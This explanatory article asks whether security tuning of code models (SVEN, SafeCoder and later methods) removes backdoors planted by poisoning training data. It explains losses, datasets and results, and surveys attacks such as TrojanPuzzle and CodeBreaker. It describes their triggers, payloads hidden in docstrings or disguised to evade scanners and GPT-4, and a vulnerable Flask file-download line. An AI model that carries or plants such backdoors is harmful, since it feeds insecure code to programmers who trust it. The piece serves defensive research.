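# Can security tuning of code models remove a planted backdoor toward insecure suggestions?

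## Planted triggers in code models and the proposal to tune them away

Security tuning is further training that makes a code-writing language model produce secure code more often. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model and that stays hidden until a particular piece of text or situation triggers it. Some researchers have proposed security tuning as a remedy for backdoors, but there is little direct evidence that it works.

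### Code completion and the ways it goes wrong

A code completion model reads what a programmer has typed so far and suggests what comes next, from a single word to a whole function. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a likely token, and repeats. Companies and research groups train these models on large collections of public code, mostly from GitHub, with little vetting. Some of that code is insecure, and the models learn from it too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an early study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot generated.

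Researchers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list that the organisation MITRE maintains. Four entries recur in the work on poisoned code models:

- CWE-89, SQL injection: text from a user ends up as part of a database command.
- CWE-79, cross-site scripting: text from a user ends up as active content on a web page.
- CWE-502, untrusted deserialization: a program rebuilds stored objects from data it should not trust.
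- CWE-22, path traversal: a program opens a file outside the folder it meant to serve.

Path traversal makes a convenient example. Suppose a programmer is building a website with Flask, a Python web framework, and has just typed the opening of a function that sends a visitor a file. Two completions look equally natural:

```python
@app.route("/files/<path:name>")
def download(name):
    return send_from_directory(FOLDER, name)          # safe
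    # return send_file(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))    # vulnerable
```

The function `send_from_directory` checks that the requested file is inside the folder. The commented-out alternative joins the folder path to the file name the visitor supplies and opens the result without checking, so a visitor can use a name containing `../` to fetch files outside the folder, such as the site's configuration. Both lines work in an ordinary test, so a busy programmer may accept either.

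A model can suggest a vulnerable line by accident, because it saw that line in public code, or because an attacker arranged it. In an attack, the vulnerable line is the *payload*, and whatever makes the model suggest it is the *trigger*. Attackers usually plant the behaviour by *poisoning*, which means publishing crafted files where someone will collect them as training data. This kind of attack is older than code models. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) recounts that Gu and colleagues first demonstrated it on image classifiers, where a small fraction of poisoned examples planted the behaviour without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

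### Three attacks, 2020 to 2024

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) applied the attack to code completion in *You Autocomplete Me*. They tested two completion systems, including a GPT-2 model they trained on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. The payloads were small: the name of an encryption mode that leaks patterns in the text (ECB), the name of an obsolete connection protocol (SSLv3), or too few iterations for turning a password into a key. The trigger was any line where a programmer makes the relevant choice, such as selecting an encryption mode. The attack added at least 800 crafted files to the training data. It raised the share of test files in which the GPT-2 model ranked the insecure option first from 0% to 100% for ECB, from 2.2% to 90.5% for SSLv3, and from 0.6% to 77.4% for the low iteration count.

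Schuster and colleagues also built a narrower attack, meant to make the model give insecure suggestions only in files that carry the marks of one repository or developer, such as a characteristic import or a copyright line. It worked best when the attacker could fine-tune the model directly, which they call model poisoning. SSLv3 then rose from 3.4% to 69.6% as top suggestion in the targeted files. In all other files it fell from 3.0% to 0.8%, because the attack set included examples of the secure choice for those files. Anyone who tested the poisoned model on ordinary files would therefore have rated it safer than the clean one. When the attacker could only contribute training files, the attack was much less selective, with SSLv3 as top suggestion 46.3% of the time in targeted files and 25.0% elsewhere.

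If the payload is in plain code, a scanner can find the insecure line and discard the training files that contain it. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks designed to avoid this. One of them, Covert, puts the poisoned code inside docstrings, the blocks of descriptive text in Python programs that scanners generally skip. TrojanPuzzle goes further and leaves part of the payload out of every poisoned file, so the model has to supply the missing piece from the programmer's own code at the time of use. The researchers ran four trials, one for each of the weaknesses listed above, and the path traversal trial uses the Flask download function.

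Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 files, of which only 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They measured success as the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. Averaged over the four trials, the success rate was 41.88% for a plain attack like that of Schuster and colleagues, 41.25% for Covert and 20.42% for TrojanPuzzle. When they doubled the clean data, halving the poisoned share, the rates fell a little, to 36.25%, 34.79% and 20.0%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was only slightly harder to attack.

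The file-download trial was among the more successful ones. After two passes over the training data, the success rates were 72.5%, 77.5% and 52.5% for the three attacks (other passages of the paper give slightly higher values for the same stage). After ten passes they had dropped to 45%, 50% and 17.5%, although the poisoned files were still in the data and no defence was applied. So further training can weaken a planted behaviour even when the training isn't aimed at security. Before any poisoning, the model already produced the path traversal flaw for 12.5% of the prompts when it had ten tries, whereas it never produced the targeted flaws in the cross-site scripting and deserialization trials.

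The trigger in TrojanPuzzle depends on the version of the paper. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* that the original attack used an explicit piece of text or code, and that a January 2024 update replaced it with the coding context, for example any function that renders a web page. The figures above come from the updated version.

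If the trigger is an explicit phrase, a tester can request the same download function with and without the phrase and compare the results, but if the trigger is the context, every request for a download function contains it. The backdoor is then a flaw in one narrow task that differs from an accidental flaw mainly in its origin. Security tuning that includes examples of safe file downloads would train the model on the trigger itself, even if nobody had discovered it. Success against a context trigger is therefore only weak evidence that tuning would work against a hidden phrase.

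Yan and colleagues' own attack, CodeBreaker, disguises the payload. They used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that it keeps its flaw but standard scanners fail to flag it. GPT-4 also fails to flag a more heavily disguised version. A team that scans its model's suggestions may therefore find nothing wrong. The planted files again numbered 160 in 80,000, this time 140 insecure and 20 secure. Their main case was a cross-site scripting flaw in Flask.

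CodeBreaker is relevant here mostly because Yan and colleagues counted insecure suggestions both with and without the trigger. They had the poisoned model complete each of 40 prompts ten times, for 400 suggestions per condition. They tested three triggers: a sentence in a comment, an arbitrary import line, and an import that Flask programmers commonly write anyway. The counts below are for the payload disguised to evade scanners.

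| Trigger | With trigger, after one pass | Without trigger, after one pass | With trigger, after three passes | Without trigger, after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a comment | 178 (44.5%) | 2 (0.5%) | 123 (30.8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Arbitrary import line | 173 (43.3%) | 73 (18.3%) | 153 (38.3%) | 15 (3.8%) |
| Common Flask import | 157 (39.3%) | 32 (8.0%) | 113 (28.3%) | 10 (2.5%) |

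The comment trigger works almost like a switch, but the two code triggers leak: after one pass over the data, the model also offers the payload fairly often when the trigger is absent. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the code triggers' resemblance to ordinary programming patterns, which makes them harder for the model to single out. A leaky backdoor is easier to notice, and seems likely to be easier to train away, because some of the bad behaviour shows up on ordinary prompts. The comment trigger is harder for a defender to deal with, since after three passes the model showed no sign of the backdoor on 400 ordinary requests.

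Yan and colleagues also watched ten programmers use a poisoned model, and nine accepted at least one of two planted payloads. The laboratory study was small, but it suggests that human review offers little protection.

Attacks have continued to develop since. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses coding style as the trigger, and *AKRASIA* (2026) plants comment and dead-code triggers (dead code has no effect on the result) in models that reason before they answer.

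### The defender's position

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* sorts defences into detecting a backdoor, removing it from a trained model, and preventing its injection during training. A team that downloads a finished model is too late for prevention, since it did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect them. Schuster and colleagues point out that developers do not typically track the history of a model's weights the way they track changes to source code, so the model file is little help either.

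Such a team doesn't know whether its model contains a backdoor, which files, if any, were poisoned, or what the trigger would be. Aghakhani and colleagues make the same assumption about their defender, because someone who knew the trigger or the payload could find the poisoned files with an ordinary text search. The payload is somewhat easier to guess than the trigger, since an attacker who wants to break into websites will probably choose among known types of vulnerability. The trigger could be any sentence, import or formatting habit.

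*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a forensic tool for a company that fine-tuned the model itself, still has the training data, and has received a user's report of a specific bad suggestion. The tool uses the report to find the training files responsible. The team with the downloaded model has neither the training data nor, so far, a bad suggestion to report.

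The team can still train the model further, and security tuning is one way to do so. Methods such as SVEN and SafeCoder need examples of secure and insecure code, which anyone can collect, but they do not need the poisoned files or the trigger. A team might want to apply them even to a model without a backdoor, because such models also write vulnerable code. If the same training also removed any backdoor, it would protect the team from an attack the team could not confirm.

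At least one group has made this claim in print. Lee and colleagues tested several kinds of security tuning on a deliberately poisoned model, and in their introduction they present the approach as an effective defence against contaminated training data. They are more guarded in their summary of the experiment, where they call the best methods promising for some backdoors but insufficient against SQL injection and path traversal, which is the flaw in the download function.

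Security tuning may also fail to remove a backdoor because these methods were designed to fix accidental insecurity. The SVEN paper, *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), observes that ordinary training gives a model no awareness of security, so in its illustrative case the model has only a 60% chance of writing the secure version. The tuning examples use ordinary prompts, where this kind of weakness shows up but a well-made backdoor does not. The model already writes `send_from_directory` on those prompts, so the examples have little to correct. None of them contains the trigger, because the defenders don't know what it is.

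Security tuning might still weaken a planted backdoor, because the payload is often an ordinary vulnerability. Training a model to avoid `send_file` on a joined path in general might carry over to prompts that contain the trigger, but whether it does, and how far, has to be tested.

### Removal, masking and the two rates

Checking whether security tuning removes a planted backdoor requires two measurements. The *untriggered vulnerable rate* is the share of completions that are vulnerable when the trigger is absent, and the *triggered vulnerable rate* is the share when it is present. For CodeBreaker's comment trigger after one pass of training, these rates are 0.5% and 44.5%. Tests of secure code generation normally report only the untriggered rate because they aren't designed to check for a trigger.

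*Removal* means the trigger no longer raises the vulnerable rate above that of a comparable clean model. *Masking* means the model looks secure on ordinary tests, but the trigger or some other condition still activates the planted behaviour.

Suppose, using invented figures for the download function, that a poisoned model writes the vulnerable line in 45% of completions when a certain comment is present and in 10% when it is absent. A team applies security tuning, tests the model on ordinary prompts, and finds that the 10% has fallen to 2%. If the triggered rate has also fallen to about 2%, and a clean model with the same tuning scores about the same, the backdoor is gone. If the triggered rate is still 40%, the tuning has only masked the backdoor, and the team is arguably worse off because it now trusts the model more. A triggered rate of 15% would be an improvement but still masking, because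 the comment would still make the vulnerable line several times as likely as it should be.

The definition uses a clean model as the baseline because models can write insecure code without being poisoned, as Aghakhani and colleagues' clean model occasionally did with the path traversal flaw. Removing a backdoor cannot be expected to make a model better than it would have been without one. For the comparison to be useful, the two models must share the same base model, the same fine-tuning apart from the poisoned files, and the same security tuning afterwards. They must also be tested on the same prompts with the trigger text left in, because a comment that mentions security, as CodeBreaker's does, could change even a clean model's behaviour.

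Many papers instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces what the attacker wanted. It is close to the triggered vulnerable rate but can differ from it in two ways. First, it may miss other vulnerabilities. Aghakhani and colleagues counted only the exact construction they had planted, so a model that wrote a different SQL injection flaw instead would have scored as a failed attack while remaining just as unsafe. Second, the rate may be counted per completion or per prompt. With CodeBreaker's comment trigger after one pass, 44.5% of individual completions were insecure, but 25 of the 40 prompts, or 62.5%, drew at least one insecure completion in ten tries. Comparing a per-prompt rate before tuning with a per-completion rate after it would therefore make an unchanged model look safer.

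## How SVEN and SafeCoder steer a model toward secure code

SVEN and SafeCoder come from the same research group at ETH Zurich, and both learn from vulnerable functions paired with the same functions after a programmer fixed them. SVEN trains a small add-on and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas SafeCoder changes the weights. Their developers tested both on models without a planted backdoor, so all the results below are untriggered. Most of them give the share of completions that are secure, which is 100% minus the untriggered vulnerable rate.

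### SVEN's training pairs

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev, who introduced SVEN in *Large Language Models for Code*, took pairs of functions from security fixes on GitHub. They treated the version before each fix as vulnerable and the version after it as secure. This only works if the commit fixed a vulnerability and changed little else, and the three public collections they started from were unreliable on both counts. One commit was labeled a path traversal fix because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix", although it only changed a directory name.

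He and Vechev checked the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs, covering nine CWEs in Python and C or C++. Of these pairs, 204 involve SQL injection, 57 path traversal and 50 cross-site scripting. None cover untrusted deserialization, the fourth weakness in the TrojanPuzzle trials. The manual checking seems to have helped. When they trained on every changed program in the same commits, about 19 times as many pairs, the model's code was less secure and less likely to work.

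In a typical pair, most of the code is the same before and after the fix, and only the changed part determines whether the program is secure. SVEN therefore gives each training program a *mask*, which is 1 for tokens in the changed part and 0 for all others. The mask marks only the changed characters in the secure version, but the whole changed line in the vulnerable one. This is because many fixes only add code, such as a call that cleans the user's input, so a character-by-character comparison would leave no tokens marked in the vulnerable version.

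### Two prefixes and three losses

A transformer model computes each new token from the internal states of all the earlier ones. SVEN puts a short sequence of learned vectors, the *prefix*, before the first token of the prompt. These vectors have the same form as the internal states of real tokens, and they influence everything the model writes afterwards. For the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, the prefix takes up eight token positions, is about 0.1% of the model's size, and took about an hour to train.

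SVEN trains two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A user who wants a safer model keeps only the secure prefix. The vulnerable prefix provides a contrast during training and lets researchers measure how far someone could degrade a model. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev warn that an attacker could build the vulnerable prefix into an open model and redistribute it. This attack would be cruder than CodeBreaker because the model would write insecure code for everyone, with no trigger to hide the behaviour.

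Training adjusts the prefixes to minimize a number called the *loss*. SVEN's loss has three parts. In the formulas, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, *x<sub>&lt;t</sub>* is everything before it, *m<sub>t</sub>* is the mask, *c* is the label of the training program (secure or vulnerable), and *¬c* is the opposite label. *P*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x<sub>&lt;t</sub>*, *c*) is the probability of the token when the prefix for *c* is in place.

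The language modelling loss teaches each prefix to produce its own kind of code:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

The loss covers only the marked tokens. At each one, the model is given the prefix that matches the program's label and assigns a probability to the token actually in the program. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is zero if they are all 1 and grows as they fall.

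The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CT} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

The fraction is the token's probability under the matching prefix divided by the sum of its probabilities under both prefixes. The loss falls as the matching prefix makes the token more likely relative to the opposite prefix. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.6 and 0.3 give the same loss as 0.06 and 0.03. SVEN therefore also needs the language modelling loss, which raises the absolute probability of the right token.

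The third part works on the unmarked tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. At each unmarked token, SVEN uses it to compare the next-token distribution the model produces with the prefix to the one the original model produces without it. This preserves the model's old behaviour where the code has no bearing on security, on the assumption that the old behaviour is worth keeping.

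The complete loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + w_{CT}\,\mathcal{L}_{CT} + w_{KL}\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, He and Vechev set the contrast weight to 4 and the KL weight to 1.6.

As a worked example, suppose the training program is the secure version of the file-download function. If we count each name as one token and ignore the brackets and comma, its return line is `return`, `send_from_directory`, `FOLDER`, `name`, and only `send_from_directory` has a mask of 1. The probabilities below are invented.

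| Token | Mask | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0 | 0.80 | not used | 0.90 |
| `send_from_directory` | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | not used |
| `FOLDER` | 0 | 0.95 | not used | 0.95 |
| `name` | 0 | 0.95 | not used | 0.95 |

With natural logarithms, the language modelling loss is −log 0.60 = 0.511. The secure prefix's share of the two probabilities is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.667, so the contrastive loss is −log 0.667 = 0.405, which becomes 1.622 after multiplying by 4.

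For the KL term, assume a single other token holds all the remaining probability at each position. At `return` the divergence is 0.80 × log(0.80/0.90) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.10) = 0.044, or 0.071 after weighting. The distributions match at `FOLDER` and `name`, so those positions add nothing. The total is 2.20.

Suppose training then raises `send_from_directory` to 0.90 under the secure prefix, lowers it to 0.05 under the vulnerable one, and brings `return` back to 0.88 under the secure prefix. The three weighted terms become 0.105, 0.216 and 0.003, and the total falls to 0.32, almost entirely because of the changes to `send_from_directory`.

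The roles swap on the vulnerable version of the line, where the vulnerable prefix learns to generate `send_file` and the contrastive loss pushes the secure prefix away from it.

### What SVEN achieved on clean models

He and Vechev tested CodeGen models of three sizes on 18 scenarios, two for each of the nine CWEs. A scenario is a hand-written prompt that a model can complete safely or unsafely, such as the opening of a function that returns an image from a folder. Each model completed each prompt 25 times. The researchers discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile, then checked the rest with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that searches code for known vulnerability patterns without running it. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds.

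The 2.7-billion-parameter model wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable one. All three model sizes were near 60% without a prefix and above 85% with the secure one. In the image-folder scenario, which is similar to the download function, the secure prefix raised the share of secure code from about 65% to 89%.

Because duplicates are removed, these rates describe the distinct programs the model wrote, not how often a user would see each one. In the image-folder scenario, more than half of the 25 completions were duplicates. Removing them may matter little for accidental flaws, but if a poisoned model repeated the same payload twenty times, it would be counted only once. A test for backdoors should therefore keep the duplicates.

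The mask was important. Of the masking schemes that He and Vechev compared, treating every token as relevant to security gave the worst results, and mixing character and line marking gave the best. Telling the model in a comment that the following code is secure gave no control over security.

SVEN also helped somewhat with vulnerabilities outside its training data. The secure share rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on 12 scenarios from four further CWEs, and from 49.1% to 57.3% on 17 scenarios from another 13 CWEs. For untrusted deserialization, the secure prefix made the model more likely to call `yaml.safe_load`. That function never appears in the training data, but He and Vechev think the improvement probably came from other functions there whose names begin with `safe_`. If they are right, the prefix learned to favor such names at least as much as it learned about deserialization, and this would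 not help with safe functions that are named differently.

### SafeCoder's instruction tuning

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which moves the security training into instruction tuning. A newly trained language model only continues text, and instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good answers. SafeCoder mixes security examples into this training, so the model learns to follow instructions and write secure code in a single run.

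Each security example has an instruction *i*, a secure answer *o*<sup>sec</sup> and a vulnerable answer *o*<sup>vul</sup>. One instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key. The secure answer uses a 2,048-bit key, and the vulnerable answer uses a 1,024-bit key, which is too short. GPT-4 wrote the instructions from the two answers and was prompted to leave out anything specific to security, so the secure version becomes the right answer to an ordinary request.

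Training goes through the mixed data in random order and picks the loss according to where the example came from. For an ordinary example it is the standard one, which raises the probability of every token in the desired answer *o*:

$$\mathcal{L}^{std} = -\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)$$

For a security example, SafeCoder adds two masked losses. The mask again marks the tokens that differ between the two answers, but this time it does so token by token in both answers.

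$$\mathcal{L}^{sec} = -\sum_t m_t^{sec} \log P(o_t^{sec} \mid o_{<t}^{sec}, i)$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{vul} = -\sum_t m_t^{vul} \log\big(1 - P(o_t^{vul} \mid o_{<t}^{vul}, i)\big)$$

The first of these raises the probability of the marked tokens in the secure answer, just as SVEN's language modelling loss does. The second is an *unlikelihood* loss, which grows as the model becomes more likely to write the marked tokens in the vulnerable answer. It serves the same purpose as SVEN's contrastive loss but doesn't need a second, deliberately insecure prefix for comparison. SafeCoder also has no KL term and instead uses the ordinary instruction examples to keep the model useful.

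The download function works out as follows. The instruction asks for a Flask function that sends a visitor the file they request. In the secure answer the marked token is `send_from_directory`. In the vulnerable answer there are two, `send_file` and `os.path.join`. Suppose the model gives them these (again invented) probabilities:

| Marked token | Answer | Before training | Loss | After training | Loss |
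|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_from_directory` | secure | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| `send_file` | vulnerable | 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| `os.path.join`, once `send_file` is there | vulnerable | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.30 | 0.357 |
| Total | | | 1.561 | | 0.513 |

As the third row shows, the loss also trains a model that has already begun the vulnerable line to continue differently after `send_file`. If the model had given `send_file` a probability of only 0.01 at the start, as a model with a well-hidden backdoor might on an ordinary prompt, that token's loss would have been 0.010.

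### Mining the fixes

Checking commits by hand limited SVEN to nine CWEs, so He and colleagues automated the search. They began with more than 145 million GitHub commits. A quick filter kept commits whose messages contained keywords linked to a CWE and dropped any that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, on the assumption that large changes are usually not pure security fixes. This left about 150,000 commits.

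The researchers then kept a fix only if CodeQL found the vulnerability before the commit and none of that type afterwards. CodeQL could analyse only about 25,000 of the remaining projects, mostly because the others depended on libraries it could not locate, and it confirmed 1,211 fixes. Two CWEs dominated the results, so the researchers removed some of those examples. After they cleaned the data, they had 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs in six programming languages. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brings the total to 1,268, covering 25 CWEs.

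Some kinds of vulnerability are still very rare in the mined data, which has 76 pairs for cross-site scripting but only one for CWE-732 (files with the wrong access permissions). SafeCoder compensates by *oversampling*. It treats each combination of CWE and language as a class and copies examples at random until every class has at least 20 for coding models or 40 for general-purpose models. In a test on a small coding model, this raised the average share of secure code and reduced its variation between training runs, though a minimum above 20 brought little further benefit. Copying doesn't add variety, so for CWE-732 the model trains on the same fix repeatedly.

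### What SafeCoder achieved, and which parts mattered

Jingxuan He and colleagues tested six models on 60 scenarios. They generated 100 programs per scenario with each model and checked them with CodeQL. The table gives each model's average share of secure programs before instruction tuning, after ordinary instruction tuning, and after instruction tuning with SafeCoder.

| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder |
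|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

The middle column is the fairer baseline because ordinary instruction tuning raised the secure share by 3 to 10 points, even though it has no security objective. SafeCoder added another 21 to 30 points. If an experiment compared a security-tuned model only with the untouched original, both gains would appear to come from the security data.

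To find out which parts of the method mattered, He and colleagues removed them one at a time on two of the models.

| Version | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Without the masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Without the newly mined data | 74.1% | 69.2% |

The masks and the unlikelihood loss both help, but the data matters most. With SVEN's pairs alone and the same losses as the full method, Phi-2 scored 69.2%, slightly below its result after ordinary instruction tuning. Many of the 60 scenarios involved CWEs or languages that SVEN's data does not cover.

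He and colleagues found the same limit when they tested SafeCoder on 15 scenarios from CWEs in neither dataset. SafeCoder raised Mistral-7B from 57.7% to 67.4%, but it barely changed CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2 and lowered StarCoder-1B from 61.4% to 57.4%. They concluded that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly to new kinds of vulnerability. This result is less hopeful than SVEN's, though the scenarios, models and prompts all differed.

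SafeCoder also fails on some vulnerabilities that were in its training data, which the averages do not show. For StarCoder-1B, the image-folder scenario improved from 15% secure after ordinary tuning to 99% with SafeCoder, and most of the other scenarios reached 100%. But the secure share dropped from 81% to 5% on a database query in Go, and from 97% to 3% on hashing a password in Python. He and colleagues do not explain these cases. The Go result is surprising because the target is SQL injection, the vulnerability with the most training pairs, although only eight of those pairs are in Go. Anyone using SafeCoder against a particular flaw would have to test that flaw in the language they use, because a good average is weak evidence that SafeCoder works there.

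### The two methods side by side

| | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A removable prefix of about 0.1% of the model's size | The model itself: all weights in the smaller models, small added matrices (LoRA) in the 7B ones |
| Starting point | A trained code completion model | A model that has not yet had instruction tuning |
| Security data | 803 pairs, checked by hand | 1,268 pairs: SVEN's, plus 465 from automated mining |
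| Other data | None | 18,000 or 33,000 ordinary instruction examples |
| What protects other abilities | KL term tying unmarked tokens to the original model | The ordinary instruction examples |
| Vulnerability types | 9 CWEs in Python and C/C++ | 25 CWEs in six languages |
| Weaknesses from the TrojanPuzzle trials | SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal | The same, plus untrusted deserialization |

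SVEN suits a team that has downloaded a finished completion model, but anyone who detaches the prefix gets the original model back, including anything planted in it. SafeCoder is designed for a team that does the instruction tuning itself. Its developers, He and colleagues, list models that have already had instruction tuning as an open problem, so a team with a downloaded assistant would be using the method outside the setting in which they tested it.

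The losses can be used regardless of which parameters are trained. To compare the two methods, mainly on how they balance security with working code, He and colleagues ran a version of SVEN that updated the whole model and had no prefixes. A later experiment described as using "SVEN" may therefore have changed the model's weights, so it is worth checking which version it used.

### Methods that followed

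Later researchers have mostly tried to overcome the shortage of real fixes. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su et al., 2025) generates its training data from the target model, the one being tuned. Another language model rewrites ordinary coding requests so that a particular CWE is likely to appear in the answers. For instance, a request to find the first non-repeating character in some text becomes a request for a web application that displays the user's input, which risks cross-site scripting. The target model answers the rewritten requests, a static analyser identifies the vulnerable answers, and the target model repairs its own code after receiving a description of what is wrong.

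ProSec then uses *preference training*, which shows the model two answers to one request and trains it to favour one of them. With *y<sub>w</sub>* for the repaired program, *y<sub>l</sub>* for the vulnerable one and *π* for the model's probability of a whole program, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

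Dividing by each program's length gives an average per token, so a short program has no automatic advantage. The loss falls as the repaired program becomes more probable than the vulnerable one by a margin *γ*; *β* sets the scale, and *σ* turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss compares whole programs, so there is no mask. ProSec includes pairs in which the request is harmless and the plain answer is preferred to the repaired one, to stop the model from adding security code where it has no purpose.

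Xu and colleagues report that their method, ProSec, reduces the share of vulnerable code by 25.2% for Phi-3-mini and 35.4% for CodeLlama-7B, relative to training on SafeCoder's data. For Phi-3-mini, the vulnerable share was 50.6% originally, 44.7% after preference training on SafeCoder's data and 33.5% after ProSec. For CodeLlama-7B, it was 52.0%, 40.3% and 26.0%. Part of the advantage comes from ProSec's dataset being about seven times as large. On a smaller test, the vulnerable share was 25.0% with ProSec's full dataset, 28.9% with a random subset the size of SafeCoder's, and 33.1% with SafeCoder's data.

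ProSec works on models that have finished all their other training, so it suits the downloading team better than SafeCoder does. However, it can only correct flaws that appear in the model's responses to the rewritten requests, and those requests would contain a hidden trigger only by chance.

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write training code from MITRE's descriptions of each CWE. One version asks the models for vulnerable programs and then for repairs. Two static analysers must both flag a program as vulnerable, and they also check the repair. Li and colleagues trained with SafeCoder's losses on the resulting 856 pairs, which cover 25 CWEs. The other version asks directly for secure programs. It produced 15,600 across 44 CWEs, which they used for ordinary instruction tuning without vulnerable examples.

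They tested both versions on CWEBench, a set of 93 scenarios covering 44 CWEs that they assembled partly from earlier benchmarks. CodeQL again checked the results, and the figures give the share of results it classified as secure. SafeCoder's developers had released only two of the four models.

| Model | Untuned | SafeCoder | Secure-Instruct, pairs | Secure-Instruct, secure code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
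| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% | not available | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% | not available | 63.4% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues report a 12.6% margin over SafeCoder, which is the average of two relative improvements. In percentage points, the gains are 9.2 for CodeLlama-7B and 6.0 for Mistral-7B. Much of this again seems to come from more data and wider coverage. When Li and colleagues cut the secure-only set to 865 programs, CodeLlama-7B scored 61.9% and Mistral-7B 62.0%, barely ahead of SafeCoder. At that size, the secure-only version also did about as well as the one with vulnerable examples. In SafeCoder's own experiments, however, dropping the unlikelihood loss lowered scores by 5 to 12 points, which suggests that how much the negative examples help depends on the data.

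The SafeCoder column is more surprising because these models wrote secure code about 60% of the time on CWEBench, compared with about 90% in their developers' tests. CWEBench includes many CWEs that SafeCoder's training did not cover, and Li and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

The gap was even wider on CWEval, a benchmark that runs the generated code against security tests instead of relying on a static analyser. CodeLlama-7B passed 17.8% of the time untuned, 17.4% with SafeCoder and 33.7% with Secure-Instruct. The corresponding figures for Mistral-7B were 20.4%, 17.4% and 27.9%, so SafeCoder gave neither model a security benefit. The original 90% holds for scenarios close to the training data, judged by the same tool that selected much of that data, and should not be read as a property of the method.

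Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, describe GoodVibe, a tuning method that identifies the neurons most involved in security and updates only those. Their own method, BRACE, involves no training. It asks a language model which CWEs a coding task might involve, looks them up in a catalogue, and adds their descriptions and remedies to the prompt.

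On a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce vulnerable code, BRACE raised the average share of safe programs to 91.2%, from 33.9% with a general instruction to write secure code. Replacing the relevant CWEs with random ones gave only 44.2%. Xu, Wu and colleagues infer that models have often learned how to write the secure version but fail to apply what they learned. BRACE can draw on that learning at inference, but it doesn't change the weights, so it could at most mask a planted backdoor.

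## What secure-code training can and cannot do to a triggered behaviour

SVEN and SafeCoder train on ordinary functions and requests, none of which contain the hidden trigger. We can partly work out from the training objectives how much such training can affect a triggered behaviour, so we do that before turning to experiments. In this analysis, any figures without a named source are invented.

### What the loss leaves open

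Suppose security tuning could produce either of two models. The repaired model writes `send_from_directory` whenever it is asked for a download function. The masked model does the same, except that it writes `send_file` on a joined path when a certain comment is present. No training example contains that comment, so both models assign the same probabilities to every training example and have the same loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the backdoor is gone, and more training on the same data would not change that.

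Which model the training reaches depends on how far its changes for ordinary prompts generalise to prompts with the comment. Training starts from the poisoned model, which already has the trigger built in, and adjusts it in small steps. Some of those steps may weaken the trigger's effect as a by-product, but nothing in the loss requires it. (A context trigger is an exception, since examples of safe file downloads do contain it.)

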